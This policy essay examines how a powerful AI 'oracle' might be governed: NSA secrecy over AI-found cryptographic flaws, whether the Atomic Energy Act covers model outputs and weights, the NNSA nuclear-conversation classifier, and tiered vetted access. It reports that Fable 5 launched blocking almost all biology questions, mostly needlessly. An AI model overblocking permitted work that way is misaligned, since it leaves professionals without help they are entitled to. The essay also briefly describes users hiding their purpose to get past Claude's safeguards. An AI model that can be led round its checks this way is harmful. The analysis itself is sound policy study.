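In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses, which had always been in the underlying mathematics. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to keep their public and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

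On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users could do with AI in this field, and let the agency see any significant finding first. The NSA had already shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the rules were meant to be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

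### What came out first

On 7 December the methods were still secret, but outsiders had learned that AI had found real weaknesses, that at least two companies had done so separately, and that the weaknesses were mathematical rather than software bugs. They also had a fair idea of where to look. Bostrom called this kind of information an idea hazard, and the history of RSA suggests a capable team can move quickly once it knows a question is worth asking.

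Some of these hints came from attempts to reassure people. When the companies said that the new standards were unaffected, they also told attackers not to bother with them. Sources told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA at the key size that protects most websites and banks, which was useful both to people worried about their bank accounts and to attackers choosing a target. Officials could have avoided such hints by saying nothing, but then few organisations would have hurried to replace their encryption.

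In 1974, IBM could repair one cipher quietly because nobody was using it yet. But the encryption at risk in 2026 was already in use all over the internet, and only its many owners could replace it. They needed a reason to spend the money, and the warning gave them one. Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their plans, but the warning also helped to drive down the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

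The existence of the findings stayed secret for perhaps four or five months, counting from the summer talks to the end of November. Outsiders can't be more precise because the companies have withheld the discovery dates. This estimate doesn't measure how long the methods stayed secret, since a foreign government may already have stolen them or worked them out without telling anyone.

### Who decided, and under what power?

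| | 1976–82 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted secrecy | One NSA employee, then the agency's leaders | The NSA and, to some extent, the companies |
| Legal basis | Export rules and the Invention Secrecy Act, then none | None announced by 7 December |
| What the public learned first | That officials were trying to suppress research | That companies might have made a breakthrough and had paused |
| How long secrecy held | About two months for Davida's order and six for Nicolai's | Several months for the existence of the findings; the methods were still secret on 7 December |
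| Result | Voluntary review of papers | Pauses, with stricter rules under discussion |

The NSA began the earlier dispute with legal threats and later asked for cooperation, whereas in 2026 it began with cooperation and is considering compulsion. Cooperation was easier to get this time because the agency had to persuade only three companies. In the 1970s it faced professors and students at many universities, whose careers depended on publishing. The companies also depend more on the government's goodwill. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the NSA has a key role in what is officially a voluntary programme for testing AI models. VandeHei writes that officials have privately held back several models.

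The pauses appear to rest on consent rather than an order. Ordinary classification would not obviously help the NSA, because it applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced. The government could gain control through a contract, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with KMS Fusion. Reuters notes that the Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally policed the spread of American cryptography, and that the government tried and failed in the 1990s to control the use and export of encryption programs.

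OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. But the NSA both protects American messages and reads foreign ones, so it has reasons to repair a weakness and reasons to keep it for its own use. If it saw every finding first, the public would have to trust it to choose repair when repair mattered more. It chose to warn people in December 2026, but outsiders can't check what it chose in cases they never heard about.

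### Should the companies stop looking?

Officials have two good arguments for restriction. The first is that nobody can steal a discovery American companies haven't made. VandeHei reports that some officials feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The second concerns messages already sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Replacing the encryption on a bank's or an embassy's computers doesn't protect old messages that adversaries have already copied, and keeping the decryption method secret may be the only way left to protect those.

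*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the case for open research. Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people should trust an encryption system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that the absence of known attacks means little if nobody has tried. Decades of such attempts in the open have given modern cryptography much of its strength. She sees AI as a powerful new tool that can help researchers find weak systems and build stronger ones. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery within one country or a handful of laboratories.

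Goldwasser objects to slowing down discovery itself, but she doesn't want companies to publish everything at once. She welcomes coordination with security agencies and thinks it is essential to handle dangerous findings responsibly while people work out the implications and prepare repairs. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. It isn't clear which way this would bias her, since such a company could lose customers if open research broke its products.

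Her distinction separates two kinds of restriction that the NSA's proposals combine. A first look at findings mainly restricts disclosure, while a pause restricts research. To see when a pause might make sense, suppose organisations need three years to replace a weak form of encryption and a rival will discover the weakness without help in two.

- If American companies find it now and warn everyone, and nobody steals the method, attackers have one year in which to use it.
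- If the companies find it now and a thief takes the method after six months, attackers have two and a half years.
- If the companies don't look, and defenders realise what has happened as soon as the rival succeeds, attackers have three years.

Under these assumptions, it is better to look for a weakness, even if a thief has access to what the companies find. But suppose the companies have already found one weakness and everyone has started the three-year replacement. Finding a second weakness in the same encryption won't make the replacement finish much sooner. If a thief takes the second method after six months, attackers can use it for two and a half years. If the companies don't look for it, the rival finds it after two years and can use it for one year. So a pause in the search is much easier to defend after the first discovery than before it.

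Even then, the pause should not cover the post-quantum standards that governments are pushing the whole economy to adopt. Anthropic's published papers made the company somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of them over the long run. If the standards have a serious flaw, it would be far easier to fix before everyone has adopted them, and a general halt to AI research on cryptography would stop the testing that could find it. One of the Reuters sources complained that the leading American companies were nearly at a standstill just when everyone was worrying about weaknesses in older algorithms.

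All of this depends on the rival's speed. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that he expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans can't: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One Reuters source said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those models are improving at the same problems, Anthropic has lost about two-thirds of its lead in this field. The 90-day figure is for general ability, though, and the gap on this kind of problem may be different.

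Clearances could make the delay much longer. A first Top Secret clearance commonly takes many months, so a researcher who applied on the day the rules began might start work well after a rival 90 days behind had caught up with today's models. Many of the companies' experts are foreign citizens, who can't normally hold a clearance. Geo News quotes the concern that some of them might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions for these people or give the work to Americans. Anyone they excluded could join a foreign competitor, already knowing which questions had worried the NSA.

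## Does the Atomic Energy Act already cover what an AI says?

The government claims a power over private discoveries about nuclear weapons that it lacks over discoveries in mathematics. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data without mentioning who or what produced the information, so the definition may already cover an AI's answers, although Congress wrote it long before anyone had such answers in mind.

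### The case for calling an answer Restricted Data

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue that the Atomic Energy Act may well cover what an AI says. They reason that a model's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb may be Restricted Data even if the model put it together entirely from public sources. Their main authority is the case against *The Progressive*, in which the government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together. Language models routinely combine ideas from different sources. They see a "high chance" of liability for such an explanation, and add that the secretary of energy could subpoena a developer to find out what its model tells people.

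The Energy Department's practice makes the argument less certain. If its 1998 rule on privately generated information covered a company's model, officials could not treat an answer as secret until the secretary or deputy secretary had signed a decision, and neither could sign decisions as fast as an oracle could answer questions.

### Are the weights secret too?

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between a model's outputs and its weights. A company that keeps the weights to itself can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs are secret. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. If nuclear secrets are embedded in those weights and the public can retrieve them, the model might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights containing the secrets might be classified. But a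 model's knowledge of a subject is usually spread over many weights that are also used for other things, so officials would probably have to treat all the weights as secret or none of them.

This distinction is hard to reconcile with the born-secret rule, under which a fact is equally secret whether it is locked in a drawer or printed in a newspaper. If a model's weights contain the fact, a filter doesn't remove it, so the filter has more to do with whether the company communicates the secret than with whether it holds it. The weights of a closed model would then also be Restricted Data, and the company's engineers would be handling them without clearances.

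A court would also have to decide what it means for weights to contain a secret. A model might have memorised a leaked document, or it might derive a bomb design from ordinary physics alone when somebody asks. The young physicists in the Livermore experiment knew no weapon secrets when they started, and it would have been absurd to call their education Restricted Data because of what they might do with it. By the same reasoning, the ability to derive a secret shouldn't make a model's weights secret, however dangerous that ability is. Most of an oracle's dangerous answers would probably be new, so this reasoning would leave its weights outside the Act. Zhang and Henderson treat AI systems that can do their own research as an open question and ask the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises the problem.

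By the time the government decided that a downloadable model's weights were secret, people would often have copies already. The government could ask a court to order an American developer or website to take the model down, but it couldn't recall those copies. The Act also can't stop a company in China, the source of the best downloadable models, from publishing one. An American who posted another copy might still be breaking the law, even though every foreign government already had the model.

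### Who communicates, and what must they know?

The Act punishes people and organisations, and a model is neither, so a prosecutor would have to charge somebody else with communicating the secret. If a company runs the model, the company is the obvious candidate, because it receives the question and sends the answer. Its model also composes the answer, which weakens any defence that the company, like a telephone company, only carries other people's messages.

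The case is harder when somebody downloads a model and runs it at home, because nobody sends him the answer. The developer communicated only the weights, perhaps months earlier and without knowing what the user would ask. So the charge depends on whether the weights contain Restricted Data. The statute's wording helps the prosecutor a little, since it covers any document or object "incorporating" such data. The objects it lists include a "model", but Congress meant a physical one.

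A prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer at least had reason to believe someone would use the data to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren largely inferred this from the danger of the article. They think a court could make the same inference about AI developers, especially those that have warned about the risk. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were substantially closer to posing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

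But the editors of *The Progressive* had read their article, and the Energy Department had told them that it contained secrets. An AI company has read hardly any of its model's answers, and a warning that models might one day help weapon-makers is much weaker than knowing that a particular answer will. Officials could write to the company to say that certain answers contained Restricted Data. If the company kept giving those answers, its position would be much closer to the magazine's, but the letter would also confirm that the answers were substantially right.

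Treating warnings as evidence of guilt would make a company that tested its models and published the risks easier to convict than one that never tested them.

Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that Warren's ruling is not binding. Even without it, the text of the statute and the government's long-standing interpretation may be enough to support the claim that an answer can be Restricted Data. The claim that a developer commits a crime when its model gives that answer is much weaker, because a court would have to follow Warren on intent in a case with very different facts, and then find that the Constitution allows the result.

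The authors also warn that the Act might block state laws on the same subject. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable in some circumstances for mass deaths from nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If Congress has reserved nuclear information for the federal government, a state might not be able to regulate a model's answers about nuclear weapons, even though it could regulate answers about biological ones.

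### Testing for secrets that the tester may not know

A company that wants to obey the Act first has to find out whether its model gives out Restricted Data. An employee without a clearance could try to get a bomb design out of the model, but he couldn't tell a correct design from a plausible wrong one. If the design was correct, he would have put a nuclear secret on an ordinary office computer. A government weapon designer could recognise a correct design, but might not be able to tell the company. For example, if he looked at ten designs and told the company to block only the third, he would have disclosed which one worked.

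Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, dealt with this by having people with security clearances test the model. From April 2024, the agency's staff tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give dangerous nuclear help. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings.

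Testing could show the agency what was wrong, but Anthropic still needed something it could use on its own computers. In August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported, the company announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes how the two sides built it:

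1. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using example prompts from the agency, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
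4. The agency checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations with the government, and the government did not have to share classified information with Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

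### How good is the classifier?

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore concerning prompts it missed. These were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 concerning ones, of which it missed 11, and 80 harmless ones. Flagging none of 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

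Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter in ordinary use, where almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so a person or another system would have to check the flagged conversations.

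Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic and found false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, but this was a fairly easy test because their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

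Anthropic also can't use the classifier to determine whether an answer is Restricted Data, because it flags conversations that resemble the agency's list. A user who asked a series of innocent-looking physics questions might receive a secret without being flagged, while someone who asked how to build a bomb would be flagged even if the answer was nonsense. This may be a sensible way to prevent harm, because it concentrates on people who seem to want a weapon, but it doesn't let the company be sure it is obeying the Act.

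Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain little more information. In those from 2025, the company says it does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests and receives only high-level measurements and guidance from the agency. So Anthropic has to trust the agency's assessment of nuclear risk, and the public has to trust what Anthropic reports about it.

### Do the new bills copy the Act?

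The Atomic Energy Act controls information, and since 1954 it has also let private companies run reactors under licence. People who cite it as a model for AI sometimes want only one of these functions. The National Interest (2025) published an argument for clear, central regulation modelled on the 1954 Act, to encourage commercial development. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) uses the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and stresses that Congress would have to grant the authority to do so.

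The bill most closely connected to nuclear secrecy is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. Utah Republican Celeste Maloy introduced it with California Democrat Sara Jacobs on 27 July 2026. It would direct the NNSA to set up a programme evaluating advanced AI for nuclear risks. According to the sponsors' summary, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give the testers secure access and technical information. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year, and the programme would last seven years.

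Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data". The bill thus uses the Act's category as something to test for. By these accounts, it does not extend the controls on information or create a licence. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told the newspaper that the bill was research and was "not putting guardrails" on AI. The definition could still matter in court, because Congress has never said clearly whether private citizens can create Restricted Data. If Congress passed a law that assumed commercial AI models could create it, Zhang and Henderson's reading would be easier to defend.

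Caprio also argued that testing the biggest companies would in effect test smaller ones, because many smaller companies train their models on answers from the big companies' models. This is doubtful because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and a foreign developer could train it further on material the American company had left out.

Other recent bills come closer to licensing:

| Bill | What developers would have to do | Could officials block a release? |
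|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC Act (Maloy and Jacobs, 2026) | Give the NNSA access for testing | The sponsors' summary mentions no such power |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, 2025) | Join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request | Only if the developer refused to take part |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, 2026) | Register each leading model and give its weights to the NSA at least 21 days before release | A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 a day |
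| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | Obtain federal approval for advanced systems | Yes |

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), provides for fines of at least $1 million a day and would have officials consider options as drastic as nationalisation. Yet a developer that joined the bill's programme and got terrible results could still release its model. The details of Senator Mark Warner's bill come from a summary, PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

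The most far-reaching proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That would presumably include a superintelligent oracle. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

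Hawley's text does not create a new category of secret information, and the published descriptions of the other three bills don't mention one. Congress is borrowing inspectors, penalties and sometimes permits from nuclear regulation, but not the born-secret rule that theorists discuss.

### What the Act would miss

The Act covers nuclear weapon designs, but normally not software flaws, ways to break encryption, or recipes for poisons or germs. An oracle could help somebody do harm in many subjects besides nuclear weapons, so the Act would probably not cover most of its dangerous answers. Nobody can give a meaningful percentage, because it would depend on what people asked and how the answers were counted.

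The Act also covers the answers for which secrecy is least essential, because governments can guard bomb material as well as information. No law makes a software flaw secret from the moment it is discovered. The Act could also cover some useful answers. An oracle that found a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations would have produced Restricted Data, much as the inventors of SILEX did.

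In June 2026, the government used export controls rather than the Atomic Energy Act to restrict whole models. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how the government made Anthropic close access to two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of such models to digital nuclear weapons, but this did not bring them under nuclear law. Fable 5 was available again by 1 July.

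Officials might instead extend the NNSA's method of classified testing to other fields. The agency could do only part of this, because the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* limits its AI research money to its nuclear security missions. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* notes an exception for helping national security programmes outside the Energy Department, if they pay the full cost and the help doesn't interfere with the agency's nuclear work.

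Another agency could set up similar tests for biology or software, but it would have less knowledge to base them on. The NNSA could write a list of warning signs because American laboratories had been designing nuclear weapons for 80 years and its staff already knew the answers they were trying to protect. If an oracle discovered a new way to cause harm, no official would know enough to put it on a list.

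## How could access to an oracle's answers be divided into tiers?

The Atomic Energy Act would not cover most of an oracle's dangerous answers, so the owner would need rules for every subject. One possibility is tiered access, in which different groups of users may receive different classes of answers. No such system exists for an oracle, but one could be based partly on nuclear practice and partly on programmes in which AI companies already give vetted customers more help than they give the public.

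### Using a model without holding it

Toby Shevlane named the general idea in a 2022 paper, *Structured Access*. AI researchers had mostly been debating whether to publish a model's code and weights or keep them private. Shevlane described another option, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it remotely, as OpenAI had done with its GPT-3 language model since 2020. The developer can refuse some uses, and users can't remove the restrictions because they don't have a copy of the model.

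Shevlane treated a model as a tool as well as a piece of information. A borrower has to come back each time he needs a tool, so its owner can stop lending it to him. But an oracle's users keep the information it gives them, and its owner can't take back an answer by closing an account. Structured access would protect the oracle itself, but its answers would need something closer to the nuclear rules.

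Tiers also work only if users need the developer's copy of the oracle, since someone who can run a good enough model at home can ignore them. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, anticipates smaller, openly published models that people can train undetected.

### Programmes for vetted users

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all lifted some restrictions for vetted customers. Most of these programmes concern computer security, because the same skills help both defenders and attackers find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most such work for this reason.

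The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page for a biology model called GPT-Rosalind. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
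| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security staff, infrastructure operators, independent researchers | Identity, purpose and account security | Analysis of malicious software, response to attacks, confirmation of flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with red teams, up to 75 users each | The same, plus evidence of professional work and tighter security | Development of attack tools for authorised tests |
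| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, up to 25 users each | An in-depth review with the US government | Research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Identity and purpose, plus a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Specialised security models |
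| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and other important defenders | The organisation's security history and ethical record | A Gemini model specialised for security |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Institutions doing beneficial biological research | Governance, controls on insiders, identity | OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences |

These checks are much quicker than a government clearance, which can take many months. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. The companies save time by checking mainly the organisation. For Red Team Access, for example, the applicant only attests that it carries out background checks on its own staff, so a spy with a respectable employer could get through.

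OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much each access tier unlocks. OpenAI gave its models advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal restrictions and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue customers get help with other work, but they get barely more help than the public with these requests, so nearly all of the extra risk comes from the organisations in Red. The test mainly measures willingness to help, and a completed request is not necessarily a successful attack.

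OpenAI has since added another level within Red. Its GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval, and Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of customers would have it at first, because it could make attackers much more effective. OpenAI also keeps its newest general models under standard restrictions for Blue customers. A tier therefore has to specify the model as well as the person, since the same permission becomes more dangerous with a more capable model.

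The companies largely leave their customers to apply the need-to-know rule. OpenAI tells institutions to give access to GPT-Rosalind only to people with a "defined, approved need". Google limits its security model to internal security teams and makes their employers track each person's use. Anthropic lets an organisation add only members of the team named in its application. If the organisation exceeds its user limit, all its users lose access until it complies.

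All of this concerns a person's job, which is little help in judging a particular question. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes life scientists who hid the purpose of their work from Claude's safeguards. In biology, a single request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project, so a check has to cover the person's other requests too.

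An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes, among its reasons for refusing an organisation, the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The nuclear system was built around military and intelligence customers.

### When the government chooses the customers

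In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the American government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The partners were organisations, so presumably many more people had access. OpenAI complied but objected to making such approval the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

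The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier that month applied only to foreign nationals. Ubergizmo's *The U.S. Government Just Put OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Under Lock And Key* (2026) notes that these included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each customer's citizenship. A rule that excludes only some users can shut down a whole service if the owner can't tell who they are.

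### One question's path through the tiers

The following hypothetical design draws on these programmes and the nuclear rules. Suppose an oracle serves the public and three vetted groups: 200,000 professionals, 2,000 specialists and a core group of 20. One of the specialists, an engineer at an electricity company, wants to find flaws in the software that controls the grid.

1. She submits her question under her own name and states which approved project it belongs to.
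2. The system checks her tier and whether the project covers the question. If she asks about a bank's software, it stops there.
3. The oracle produces an answer, which the system holds. Every answer is secret by default until somebody or something has graded it.
4. A separate program grades the answer by how much harm a reader could do with it and what else the reader would need. It sends doubtful cases to human reviewers.
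5. The engineer receives the full answer, a reduced version or a refusal. The reduced version might contain repaired code but no working attack.
6. The system logs who asked, what she asked, the grade and what it released.
7. It sets a date for reviewers to reconsider the grade.

The need-to-know check comes before the oracle answers, so that if a request is refused, there is no answer to steal. The third step makes answers secret by default, as the born-secret rule does for nuclear information, but for a much shorter time, perhaps a second for a harmless answer about cooking.

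Doubtful answers would take longer because people would have to review them. If the oracle answered a million questions a day and the grader sent one in 1,000 answers to human reviewers, they would receive 1,000 a day. At an hour each, that would take 125 full-time reviewers, six times as many people as the core group. Some would read answers meant only for that group, so the owner would have to count them among the people who know the secret. Showing each answer to only one or two reviewers would limit how many people see it, but those reviewers may miss answers that are dangerous when combined.

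Anthropic already limits the answers it gives to some biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology question, the system passes it from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. This is safer than relying on the stronger model to withhold information, because the weaker model can't reveal information it doesn't have. It would work less well with a superintelligent oracle, because the weaker model's answer might be useless if only the oracle could solve the problem.

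Fable 5 also shows how much a cautious default can block. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut the questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Most of the original blocking was therefore unnecessary by the company's later standards. Fable 5 still sends questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't rely on it, and Anthropic has set up a separate verification programme for them. An oracle's owner who began with default secrecy in every subject could expect complaints from every profession.

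The review date should depend on how fast rivals are moving. The Seitz task force proposed expiry dates of one to five years for military secrets. If rivals find an answer at an average rate of *r* per year, reviewers could reconsider it once there is an even chance that rivals have found it. That takes 1.4 years if *r* is 0.5, and two months if *r* is 4, the rate for a rival about three months behind.

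The owner could also do something that nuclear officials couldn't, which is to test the competition directly. It could run the best downloadable models on its own computers and ask them the same question every month. Once one of them gave the right answer, there would be little reason to keep that answer from the oracle's vetted users. (Asking a rival company's model over the internet would reveal the question.)

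### Why an answer is harder to guard than a document

Officials can track and destroy the copies of a secret document, but deleting every copy of an oracle's answer would achieve very little, because anyone who can ask the question again can recreate it. The oracle's owner therefore has to guard against every form of the question, including versions that are reworded, translated or divided into many parts that each look innocent. Several people might each ask a few of the parts, and to catch them the owner would have to record everyone's questions and compare them across users.

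The existing programmes have begun to do this. Anthropic requires members of its security programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. It plans to let eligible customers keep the data in storage they control.

Customers have good reasons to want this, since a question can be as sensitive as its answer. The engineer's question reveals which software runs the grid and that the company is worried about it. A defence ministry's question about whether a particular submarine is detectable would interest an enemy even without the answer. A log of the core group's questions would list what the best-informed people in the country fear or want, and a spy might prefer it to any single answer. The system could at least avoid giving users extra hints by wording every refusal the same way, whether the answer was too dangerous, outside the user's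 project or unknown to the oracle.

Theft of the weights would defeat all the tiers, because the thief could ask the oracle anything and ignore the grades. As with stored answers, even a small yearly risk of theft outweighs the risk from a small group of readers, so an owner who could take only one precaution should guard the weights rather than vet the core group more carefully.

### How long would each tier keep a secret?

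The earlier formula for a secret's median lifetime, ln 2/(*pN* + *r*), applies to each tier. The values here are invented. If each person leaks at a rate *p* of 0.0001 a year, a tenth of the estimate for wartime Los Alamos, then *pN* is 0.2 for the 2,000 specialists. With no rivals (*r* = 0), the median is 0.69/0.2, or about 3.5 years. If *r* is 0.5, it falls to 0.69/0.7, or about one year.

| People in the tier | No rivals | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 4 |
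|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 347 years | 1.4 years | 63 days |
| 2,000 | 3.5 years | 1 year | 60 days |
| 200,000 | 13 days | 12 days | 11 days |

Tight tiers add little to an answer's lifetime once rivals can find the answer themselves. With no rivals, restricting an answer to 20 people instead of 2,000 adds more than 340 years to its median lifetime. The same restriction adds less than five months if *r* is 0.5 and three days if *r* is 4.

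The formula gives a rough rule for the size of a tier. Readers and rivals are equally likely to end the secret when *N* equals *r*/*p*, which is 5,000 people if *r* is 0.5. A secret shared with a tier of this size lasts half as long as it would if nobody could read it, so excluding more people can at most double its lifetime. In a much larger tier, readers are the main danger, and cutting their number greatly extends the secret's lifetime. Keeping an answer from the 200,000 professionals raises its median lifetime from 12 days to a year.

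Restricting an answer also excludes people who could have done something useful with it. Suppose the answer describes a flaw that 2,000 specialists could repair in three months and 20 people could repair in a year. With *r* at 0.5, the flaw has an 84% chance of staying secret for three months in the larger tier and a 61% chance of staying secret for a year in the smaller one. The larger group is more likely to finish the repair before the flaw leaks, even though leaks happen faster in that group.

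The weakest assumption is that everyone leaks at the same rate. The owner would vet 200,000 people less carefully than 20, so *p* would probably be higher in the widest tier, and the secret might last only a day or two. And *r* will vary between answers. If the oracle is far ahead of its rivals, some of its answers may have an *r* close to zero, and restricting those to the core group could protect them for a long time, though the owner would have to guess which ones they were.

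The companies' programmes are already large enough for these calculations to matter. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counts more than 650 partners in Google's programme. If each gave ten employees access, 6,500 people would have it. At the same *p*, a secret they all knew would have a median lifetime of about 13 months with no rivals. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google's safety framework treats releases to trusted researchers and governments as "low-risk" and distinct from public deployment. That is reasonable for a model whose misuse would do limited harm, but a restricted release on this scale is closer to a delayed public release when the answer could kill a great many people.

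### Releasing the product without the method

An owner can avoid some of these problems by letting people benefit from an answer they never see. Anthropic's security programme allows this through what it calls a managed service, in which an approved company's staff use the model on a customer's behalf. The customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as repaired code, and never questions the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for products that let users direct the model.

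This arrangement lets many people benefit without making each of them a possible leaker. If 50 staff serve 10,000 customers, only 50 people know the method. With *p* at 0.0001 and *r* at 0.5, the method stays secret for a median of about 1.4 years. If the customers knew it too, the median would be about five and a half months.

Medicine is a promising field for tiered access. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. If an oracle designed a vaccine by a method that could also make the disease worse, a few laboratories could use the method while everyone else received the vaccine. Doctors could test the vaccine in trials without knowing how the oracle had designed it.

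Unfortunately, some products reveal the methods behind them. Software fixes do this, and a pill can too if a chemist analyses it. The owner would have to judge how much of the secret a skilled person could recover from the product.

Secrecy about the method also makes a product harder to trust. Unexplained design choices in IBM's encryption standard, for example, had this effect. Sometimes the owner can prove a result without revealing the method. For example, someone who claims to have broken a cipher can decrypt a test message chosen by a sceptic. But no such quick test can show that a large program has no hidden flaws.

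### What the top tier gains

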